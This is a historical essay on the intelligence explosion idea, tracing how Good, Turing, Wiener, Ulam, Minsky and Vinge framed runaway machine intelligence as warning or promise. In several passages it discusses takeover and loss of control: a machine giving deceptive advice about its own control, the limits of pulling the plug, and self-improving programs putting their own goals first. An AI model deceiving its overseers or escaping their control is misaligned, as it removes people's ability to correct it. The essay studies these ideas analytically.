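# Warning and promise in the history of the intelligence explosion idea

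## What the idea says, and how to tell a warning from a promise

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine intelligence that begins when machines can design machines better than themselves. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote of such an "explosion" in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a research lecture for IBM, and gave the idea its full name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and company heads have argued about it ever since. Some expect it to end disease and poverty, some expect it to end the human race, and a fair number expect one or the other depending on what people do beforehand. The emphasis seems to have shifted back and forth between hope and fear over nearly seventy years.

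### The argument in steps

Good's reasoning is short enough to set out in full:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
2. An ultraintelligent machine, Good's term for one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, would therefore design machines better than people can.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself.
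4. The new machine is a better designer again, so the process repeats.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put this into a stricter form, distinguishing three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

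The argument depends mostly on its last premise, and in particular on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on, as in an example Chalmers raised, each generation still designs a better one, but there is no explosion because intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point.

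Chalmers thought the thesis had some plausibility. He argued that the difference in ability between Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, and an average person is fairly small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, drew the opposite lesson from the history of research, in which easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling capacity at a regular pace only by spending vastly more on research, because the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Neither point is decisive, since Turing is a single, hand-picked case and the chip figures describe human researchers, who do not become more numerous or more able each time a chip improves. The explosion argument is about researchers who would. How large the gain per generation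 would be is an empirical question that argument alone can't settle.

Chalmers also qualified every premise with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a collective decision to stop. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, where people or machines decline to take the next step or actively prevent it. This matters for the history of the idea because a writer who asks the world to stop is trying to bring about a defeater, and that request makes sense only if the explosion is conditional. A writer who thinks the explosion is inevitable can ask people to prepare or to hurry, but can hardly ask them to stop it.

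More recent writers have replaced Good's single machine with an industry. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops. AI systems improve AI software, improve chip technology, and take over chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model, and AI will probably automate it first. Chip production has the longest delay because it requires building factories. Software alone might be enough for an explosion, or it might also take chip technology, or all three loops. The logic is still Good's, but the speed depends on which loops AI can automate.

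### Three ideas that share a word

Much of the literature calls all this "the singularity", an unfortunate name because people also use it for other things. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings then in use. One of them, the point at which progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down, is nearly the opposite of the rest. Three groups of meanings dominate the list. The clearest account of how they differ is a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog of the institute he founded (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007).

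Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. The explosion takes off if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

A second is accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technology helps to make more technology, so change now comes faster than it did five hundred years ago. A bolder version claims that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. None of this requires a machine smarter than its makers. The growth is also usually slower than an explosion requires. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year needs almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even one doubling every two years needs twenty. Most writers on the explosion have meant faster growth than this.

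The third is a limit on prediction, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole that light cannot escape. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge originally used the word "singularity" in this sense. To know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess as well as it does. By the same reasoning, nobody today could say what minds far better than ours would do.

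In their modest forms, the three senses support one another. Change is speeding up, it may soon produce minds better than ours, and the results would be strange. The bold forms contradict one another, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post points out. Suppose someone extends today's curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to make a forecast for 2099. The forecast contradicts the event horizon, because it claims to predict what superior minds will do. It also contradicts the explosion, because progress would leave the old curve once the machines took over the research. Many authors use all three senses on one page, and they may not be making a single coherent claim.

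The mathematical sense of "singularity", a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date, also causes confusion. It enters the discussion through what Chalmers called the speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and computers of human ability do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers accepted, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who took it literally. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) used "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level and "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time, and one can expect the first while doubting the second entirely.

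### Why the definitions carry no verdict

None of the three ideas settles whether the result would be good. Accelerating change is a claim about rates, and a curve of computations per dollar has the same shape whether people spend the computations on medicine or on weapons. The event horizon, taken strictly, rules out a verdict of any kind. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, then a warning about that world is as baseless as a promise. (In practice few writers who invoke the horizon stay silent about what lies behind it.)

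Chalmers showed why we can't assume that more intelligence must be good or that machines cleverer than us must be bad, though many people do. His argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a general notion of intelligence, only a capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming skill, where better programmers build still better programmers. Other abilities grow explosively with it only to the extent that they correlate with it. He thought such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he expected wisdom to correlate rather poorly with some measures of intelligence. He mentioned the end of disease and the end of humanity as possible results, but declined to say whether the explosion would be good or bad.

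Hutter makes the same point about physical quantities with a thought experiment. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers. People outside would soon lose track of what was happening inside, but they could watch from a safe distance. An outward explosion converts more and more matter into computers, so people outside would have to compete for resources with something much cleverer than they are. Intelligence might rise just as steeply in both, but Hutter judged the first interesting and the second a threat because of the difference in how much matter they use.

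So the value of the outcome depends on what the machines aim at, who controls them, and how much room they leave for anyone else. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) leaves that value open, defining its subject only as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. Thorstad, who thinks the hypothesis false, also describes two possible outcomes of the same growth curve. In his account, people live on as digital copies of themselves if all goes well, but if all goes badly, the machines can make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will.

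Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, observed that people use "singularity" for two different scenarios. In one, software becomes superintelligent, meaning far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, and writers mostly fear it. In the other, humans become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and writers mostly look forward to it. If a community discussed brain implants in the 1990s and software in the 2010s, its writings would grow much darker even if no member had changed their mind about either. A historian who didn't check whether the subject had changed could badly misread this as a change of mood.

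### Three questions to put to a text

A better way to compare documents written decades apart is to ask three questions of each: what outcome the writer expects, what the writer thinks decides it, and whether the writer asks readers to build faster, build carefully, wait, or stop. Together, the answers make up the text's framing. Tone and the word "singularity" are both poor guides to it.

On the first question alone, a text is a warning if its writer expects harm and a promise if its writer expects benefit. Many texts are neither, because the writer expects harm under one condition and benefit under another. For those, the answers to the second and third questions give most of the information. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, treats the outcome as open. It lists challenges such as new weapons, the rights of digital beings and seizure of power by whoever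 controls superintelligence, and describes them as "forks in the road of human progress". It argues that the outcome depends on how well people handle these challenges, and calls for preparing in advance.

One answer can also change while the others stay the same. Suppose an engineer publishes two pamphlets, one in 1990 and one in 2010. In both she expects the first ultraintelligent machine to kill everyone unless its designers settle its aims before they switch it on. In 1990 she believes that her own careful laboratory is ten years ahead of some reckless competitors, so she asks for money to build faster. By 2010 the competitors have caught up, and she asks governments to stop the work everywhere. Her first two answers have not changed, but her third has gone from one extreme to the other because she no longer believes her laboratory is ahead. A historian who compared only her requests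 would wrongly conclude that she had stopped being an enthusiast and come to expect disaster.

Chalmers recalled encountering this reasoning when he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether their government might try to prevent AI of human level or beyond because of the risk of an explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. They could hold this view without denying the danger, because the danger was the reason to keep going.

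The first question also needs care, because a writer can expect an outcome without disliking it. Most people would call the wholesale replacement of humans by machines a catastrophe. Chalmers agreed that it would plausibly be bad from the human point of view, but he saw a case for calling it good from a neutral one, at least for anyone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity. A writer who holds this view can predict the end of humanity and welcome it. It therefore helps to record both what the writer expects to happen and for whom the writer thinks it good.

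### A short chronology

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published his recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Good's lecture appeared the next year and his better-known paper in 1965. Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of superhuman intelligence in 1983, and his 1993 essay made this use much more widely known. By then transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, had taken up the idea, including the mostly Californian and libertarian Extropians. Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005, and annual Singularity Summits ran from 2006 to 2012. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which likens humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". In July 2026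 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both declared that the singularity had arrived.

Some of the best-known figures fit badly with the hypothesis that the idea began as a warning from mathematicians, became a promise from transhumanists and then became a warning again. Good named both utopia and extermination in a single sentence in 1959, and he opened the abstract of his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* recounts that Bostrom joined the "quasi-utopian" transhumanist movement some two decades before he became famous for his warnings. He may have changed his mind in between, or he may have believed in both the promise and the danger all along and changed only the emphasis.

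## The mathematicians' papers, 1948 to 1970, and Good's later change of mind

Most of the founders' statements that later writers quote come from works on other subjects. Von Neumann was lecturing on machines that copy themselves, Ulam was writing an obituary, and Good spent most of his 1965 paper on the workings of the brain. The passages about runaway machines are short, and other people's books left words out of several of them. With those words restored, some of these men seem more alarmed, and others less.

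### Machines that build more complicated machines

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, came to the subject through a puzzle in biology. A machine is normally more complicated than what it makes, since it needs both the plan of the product and the equipment to carry it out. One would therefore expect complexity to fall with every generation, but living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods evolution has turned simple organisms into complicated ones.

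In a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948, von Neumann described how an automaton, his word for natural and artificial machines alike, could do the same:

1. One part of the automaton builds any machine whose description it receives.
2. Another part copies descriptions.
3. A control unit has the first part build the machine and the second copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine.
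4. Somebody gives the whole assembly a description of itself. It builds a duplicate, complete with the description, and the duplicate can build another.
5. If the description also covers some extra machine, the assembly builds that too, and so makes more than a copy of itself.

He drew the general conclusion in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Automata below a critical size can only produce simpler automata, but above that size the process "can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Muehlhauser (2012) included the passage in a timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI, understandably, since it describes the same loop as the intelligence explosion idea in similar language.

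But a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent or better at designing other machines. In von Neumann's scheme, the novelty comes from whoever wrote the description, or from an accidental change in it that works like a genetic mutation. The machine doesn't work out how to improve the one it builds. Von Neumann also expressed neither hope nor fear about the result. It is unclear whether his lectures influenced Good. The Pasadena lecture was published in 1951, but the Illinois lectures, which contain the word "explosive", were not published until 1966, a year after Good's best-known paper.

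### One sentence in an obituary

The phrase "essential singularity" comes from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society by a friend of twenty-five years. It appears in a paragraph about the value of science. Von Neumann knew that mathematicians judge their work partly by its beauty, and he worried that civilisation might come to care less about abstract science. Ulam quotes him as saying "The interests of humanity may change", so that entirely different things may occupy people's minds. Ulam then recalls a conversation about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster. The changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In the next paragraph he turns to von Neumann's sense of humour.

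Ulam put quotation marks around the remark about humanity's interests but not the one about the singularity. He seems to be summarizing a conversation in his own words, so the word "singularity" may be his rather than von Neumann's. He doesn't date the conversation or separate his own remarks from von Neumann's. Judging by the paragraph, neither man was talking about thinking machines.

He also seems to have given the sentence little thought. At the end of 1957, Ulam sent a draft of the obituary to Robert Oppenheimer, then head of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had worked (archived correspondence, Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Ulam apologised for writing it in haste and asked what to omit or add. Oppenheimer answered that he "would not change a word". Ulam revised some phrases before publication, but the singularity sentence was printed unchanged.

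In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, however small the region around the point. The function e^(1/z) has one at zero. On the next page of the obituary, Ulam says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Nobody can continue a function through an essential singularity. If Ulam meant the two images to fit together, his sentence is about a limit on forecasting, the sense Vinge later popularized, but he may equally have just liked the phrase.

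Vinge noticed that the sentence differed from his own idea. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he remarked that von Neumann appears to be "still thinking of normal progress" and not of superhuman intellect. Kurzweil was less careful in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he left off the opening words about a conversation and presented the rest as something von Neumann had said.

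Von Neumann's own essay on the future, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), is better evidence of what he believed. Writing for a business magazine, he traced a coming crisis to the size of the earth. He argued that since the eighteenth century, faster technology had mostly made operations larger rather than shorter, because human reactions and habits set their pace. Companies, armies and states spread over more territory, and the room to spread absorbed the tensions that technology created, but by the 1950s that room was running out. He thought that nuclear weapons would soon make existing nations as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He looked ahead as far as 1980 and said that nobody could tell how the crisis would end.

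Von Neumann's essay also deals with nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate, but machines that outthink people are not part of the crisis it describes. He didn't ask anyone to stop, either. He argued that banning a particularly obnoxious technology would fail, because the sciences are so intertwined that only an end to all technological progress would work, and he wrote that "for progress there is no cure." The closing lines, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, are mildly hopeful. They say that humanity has come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble", and now needs patience, flexibility and intelligence.

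The conversation that Ulam remembered was probably about this crisis, since it has the same acceleration and the same sense that ordinary affairs cannot go on. Ulam adds that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. The evidence suggests that he feared war between nuclear powers on a crowded planet. Both the enthusiasts and the worriers who claim him as the first prophet of superhuman machines rely on a sentence that Ulam wrote.

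### Turing's distant danger and Wiener's near one

Alan Turing, unlike von Neumann, wrote about machines cleverer than people. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk he gave in Manchester in 1951, he said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He said the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, whose inhabitants destroyed their machines because they feared this. Turing's tone was light, and he joked that intellectuals afraid for their jobs would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He did not describe Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, and he did not urge anyone to hurry or to stop.

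Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio talk the same year. Wilks (2019) quoted the talk as a warning in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London. Even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species, and this new danger "can give us anxiety". The quotation joins sentences that are some way apart in the talk. Between them, Turing compared the prospect with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

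Those words show Turing taking a theoretical possibility seriously but placing it far off. Leaving them out makes him seem to be raising an alarm. His two talks of 1951 are compatible, since machines might take centuries to start thinking well and then pass us quickly. He expected mere imitation of people much sooner. In 1950 he had predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes.

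Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, thought the danger had already arrived. His essay "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, included the example of a draughts program that had learned to beat its creator, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel. A machine that learns can find strategies its makers did not foresee, and it may act too fast for them to step in. Wiener compared such machines to the magic charm in the story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He concluded that if we use a machine we can't interrupt, "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want.

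A machine that is fast and follows instructions literally is enough to create this danger. It doesn't have to be more intelligent than a person, let alone build its own successors. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and carries out only its programmers' intentions. I think most readers would now say that his reply misses Wiener's point, because the couple in the story also got what they had asked for.

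### Good's four texts

Good put the two concerns together a year before Wiener's essay. In the 1959 lecture for IBM, he described an explosion after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer have to work. He wrote that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on "how the problem is handled by the machines". He added, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." People could therefore influence the outcome by choosing the machines' aim beforehand, but Good offered no method for doing so.

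The date matters because the best-known account of Good's life puts the idea later. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter from *Our Final Invention* (2013), the documentary filmmaker Barrat writes that IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns, and that the idea of the intelligence explosion began with Good's talks two years later. But the 1959 lecture already includes the explosion, the utopia and the extermination.

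In 1962 Good edited *The Scientist Speculates*, subtitled "An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas", and wrote a chapter for it on the social implications of AI. That October he gave the first of the talks on which he based his most famous paper. He finished a draft in April 1963, amended it slightly in May 1964, and published it in 1965, so sources date it to either 1964 or 1965.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is mostly about neuroscience. Good wanted to explain thought with a "subassembly" theory, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells that fire together become linked. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. Computers might send pulses a million times faster than the brain, but Good thought the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", doing an enormous number of things at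 once. He judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, and expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

Good weighed hope against fear in a less familiar passage. On British television in August 1962, the scientist B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. An ultraintelligent machine might cost perhaps twice as much as a human-level one. To estimate its value, Good started from a claim that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". He suggested a "megakeynes", a million times the value of Keynes, because the machine would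 give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. In the next sentence, he raised the opposite possibility, that the human race would become redundant.

Good was joking about the unit, but he seems to have been serious about the uncertain sign. He was sure the machine would matter enormously but unsure whether it would be a benefit or a loss. He went on to ask whether such a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle it when it became obsolete. He expected the end of disease to cause overpopulation and cheap robots to cause unemployment, and he hoped the machines would help solve these problems. He thought people would fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even love them.

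The same doubt appears in the paper's most quoted sentence. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it turned out to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat takes this to mean that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to learn how from the machine. That seems right, and it makes the condition more worrying than it sounds, because a machine must already be fairly obedient before anyone can trust its advice on how to keep it obedient. A machine trying to escape could give bad advice, and its makers would have trouble detecting it. In 1959 Good had told people to give the machine the right aim, but by 1965 he was hoping that it would be docile enough to help.

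Good's 1970 paper, "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers", is more practical. He expected the machine in about 1993 or 1994 and wanted an association to discuss its implications and the safeguards thoroughly beforehand. He also explained why people might not be able to rely on pulling the plug, a reassurance Turing had mentioned in passing. A power switch protects people only if they notice in time that they need it and can bear to lose what it turns off. In the world Good had imagined in 1959, where machines do all the science and nobody works, people would lose nearly everything by turning the machines off. The paper had little influence, and it seems nobody cited it for its discussion of superintelligent machines until 2012.

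### Why survival should depend on a machine

If Good was unsure whether the machine would help or harm us, his opening claim in the 1965 paper is odd: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He didn't explain there what would otherwise kill us. Barrat suggests the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, problems so complex that only better thinking could solve them. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2026), also thinks Good feared that we would kill ourselves off without the machine.

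The circumstances fit, though they don't prove a motive. Good gave his first talk on the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. In his acknowledgements, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes, he thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that worked for the American military. Barrat suggests a more personal motive. Good had used early computers against Nazi Germany at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, and a man who had seen machines help to save his country might expect a better machine to save the world. Barrat admits that he made this connection himself and that Bletchley did not lead directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good himself gave a technical reason in a 1996 interview, saying he had come to think that neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

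The Cold War reading does make the claim consistent with the doubts. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, and that an ultraintelligent machine would remove the danger. Builders in a hurry finish in ten years and run a 20 per cent risk that the machine destroys us. Careful builders take fifty years and cut that risk to 5 per cent. Humanity's chance of survival is about 72 per cent if the builders hurry and only 57 per cent if they take care, because forty more years of nuclear danger add more risk than the extra care removes. If the yearly chance of nuclear war ending civilisation were 0.1 per cent instead, humanity's chance of survival would be 79 per cent with hurry and 90 per cent with care, so it would be better to wait.

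The machine is equally dangerous in both cases, but the advice changes because the danger of doing without it is different. Good never published such a calculation, and his conclusion also depends on assuming that the machine would prevent a war. A machine controlled by one superpower might start a war instead. But someone who reasoned this way in 1965 could call for building the machine early while thinking it quite possible that it would kill everyone.

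### "Extinction"

Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught from 1967, to talk to people who had known him. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and closest friend for about thirty years, told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but said she would have to look through his papers. The papers she gave Barrat included a short autobiography from 1998. The IEEE Computer Society, an association of computing professionals, had given Good its Computer Pioneer Award that year and asked him for a biography. He submitted one, but nobody read it out at the ceremony.

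Writing about himself in the third person, Good recalled the sentence about the survival of man, which he had written during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

This comes closest to confirming the Cold War reading, though it dates from more than thirty years after the paper. It also shows that fear of the machines was only part of what had changed. Good had mentioned extermination as early as 1959, but he later gave up the belief that people could choose, either by setting the machine's aims or by founding an association in time. When he asked for early construction in 1965, his reason was probably rivalry between nations. By 1998 that rivalry had led him to think that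 nobody could stop, and he asked for nothing because he expected the competitors to go ahead whatever anyone said.

The end of the Cold War might explain why Good changed his mind, since a smaller danger of war makes waiting the better choice in the calculation above. Good tied his old view to the Cold War in his note, which gives this explanation some support, but he didn't write that the world had become safer and could now wait. It is also hard to tell how firmly he held the new view, because he wrote "suspects", in a few lines of a note about his career. The note doesn't show when he changed his mind.

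Almost nobody could have known about the note, and Barrat thought that Pendleton was probably the only person who did. It stayed among Good's papers for fifteen years, until *Our Final Invention* came out in 2013, four years after his death. During that time, transhumanists, philosophers and the first AI safety researchers argued about his idea knowing only his published work, where the word was still "survival". In 2005 Virginia Tech, his university, reissued three pages of the 1965 paper as a technical report by Good, with the opening sentence unchanged. The reprint doesn't show that Good still held that view, but it gave readers no hint that he had changed his mind. The note is good evidence of what one founder came to think, but it can't explain why other people became more worried before 2013.

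### The missing proviso

Barrat complains that writers on the singularity almost always leave out Good's sentence about survival and the second half of his sentence about the last invention, which contains the proviso. Without the proviso, Good's conditional promise becomes unconditional. If optimists had been the ones to drop it, that would help explain how a paper that expressed unease came to be seen as hopeful.

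The best-known works only partly support this. Vinge quoted the proviso in his 1993 essay and complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. Bostrom quoted it in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Chalmers left it out in 2010, ending the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make". In his 2005 history of the word "singularity", Kurzweil wrote that Good described intelligent machines designing their next generation without human intervention, but he did not mention docility there. The shortened version also circulates online, where one collection of quotations from Good puts a full stop after "ever make".

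So it is too strong to say that the proviso is "almost always" cut. Cutting it is also not a reliable sign of optimism. Kurzweil was an optimist, but Chalmers cut it too, and he spent much of his article on how people might constrain the machines. He may have wanted only the argument for the explosion and ended the quotation where that argument ended.

Barrat's point about survival is better supported. Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom all began their quotations at the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, leaving out the opening sentence. That cut probably misleads more than the other, because it removes Good's reason for wanting the machine soon. Someone who has read only the famous paragraph, even with its proviso, would not guess that he thought it dangerous to wait.

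Two people who went back to the paper in 2026 did notice the sentence. Williams (2026), in *Musing On AI From 1964*, a short piece for the electronics site Hackaday, called it "a bold thesis" and then asked whether current AI is the kind of machine Good had in mind. Williams doubted it, since Good thought a breakthrough would require a better understanding of the brain, and the brain seems unlikely to be just a very large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

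Kaufman posted his rereading of Good's paper on 15 November, days after forecasters at the AI Futures Project had estimated that an intelligence explosion would start in 2027. He had only ever seen one paragraph of the paper cited, and found that the first sentence "reads very differently now". Good had used "last invention" to mean that people would never need to invent anything again. Kaufman took the phrase to mean that people would give up their influence over the future, and so would have to get this invention right at the first attempt. He thought that disastrous mistakes were likely at the present pace, and that the proper response to anyone building such a machine was "do not do that". He had spent part of the day before he posted at a protest for AI regulation.

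## Vernor Vinge's essays and the word "singularity"

Vernor Vinge came to the idea of an intelligence explosion through a problem with his plots. He taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction mostly during the holidays. He liked grand stories about interstellar empires, but he also wanted to get the science right. An interstellar empire is probably centuries away, and if technology keeps improving, people will have built minds smarter than their own long before then. No human writer can realistically describe what such minds would do.

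### A wall across the future

Vinge said in a 2003 interview with Blaschke that he first called this barrier a singularity in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* is his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. He wrote there that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a turning point nobody could see past, like the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled some science fiction writers. In his view, a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

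Vinge is making a forecast when he writes "soon," but the consequences he describes are for storytellers, who can use a nuclear war to keep their plots workable. In his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he instead made the laws of physics vary across the galaxy so that superhuman minds can exist only in its outer regions.

His 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* is about the people a singularity leaves behind. They have travelled forward in time inside sealed bubbles, and those who come out after a certain date in the twenty-third century find the earth empty. Aliens may have killed everyone, or humanity may have risen to some new form of existence. A detective asks the most advanced survivors what they think happened, but nobody has proof, and the empty planet would look much the same in either case.

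The novel leaves open whether humanity died out or rose to a higher state, so readers could decide for themselves. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* takes the hopeful view, comparing the earth to a playground that an evolving humanity has left behind. Vinge carried the novel's doubt about humanity's fate into his non-fiction.

### Minsky's three risks

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote an afterword to *True Names*, Vinge's 1981 novella about hackers who meet in a simulated world. In a version dated 1 October 1984, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984), he predicted that programming as people knew it would end. Instead of writing out each step, people would express what they wanted, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code.

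He saw three risks in this:

1. Servants who choose their own methods may misread the goal, and the owner may not notice until it is too late. Minsky's examples included "The Monkey's Paw", the story Wiener had used in 1960.
2. People don't have a single clear wish waiting to be put into words. They have mixed and conflicting ones, so a better way of giving instructions would not be enough.
3. People will be tempted to build programs that make themselves more and more powerful, partly to save the effort of working out what they want. With such machines, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

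The third risk combines self-improvement with Wiener's worry about purposes, as Good had briefly done in 1959. Minsky added a reason why even an honest and careful designer would find it hard to specify the right purpose. But he blamed the danger on careless design, so careful design might still avoid it. Vinge came to think that a superhuman machine would escape human control no matter how carefully people built it.

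### The thirty-year forecast

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

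Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range. But one minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another suspected that the gap might be as large as ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, a thousandfold gap would close in about twenty years, by 2012, and a ten-billionfold gap in about sixty-six, by 2058. Vinge also expected software to need many false starts after the hardware was ready, though he seems to have allowed little extra time for them.

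He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might wake up, together with their users.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each had a 30 per cent chance of success by 2030 and the four were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. But they aren't independent. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in notes he added in 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he said that the fourth does too, indirectly. A stall in hardware would hold back all four, so having four routes adds less confidence than it would if they were independent.

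### Why neither a ban nor a cage would work

Vinge thought competition would keep the work going even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A ban on such advances, he argued, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In Chalmers's terms, Vinge was ruling out a collective decision to stop as a defeater.

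But Vinge also argued that nobody would control the result, which weakens this argument. If the winner of the race loses control along with everyone else, winning is worth nothing, and frightened governments have a good reason to agree to stop. His argument is stronger for the intermediate steps, because each improvement benefits whoever makes it and nobody may be able to tell which step is the last safe one. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". A ban would then depend on people recognising a dangerous step in advance and checking that their rivals haven't taken it. The paper doesn't discuss how they might do either.

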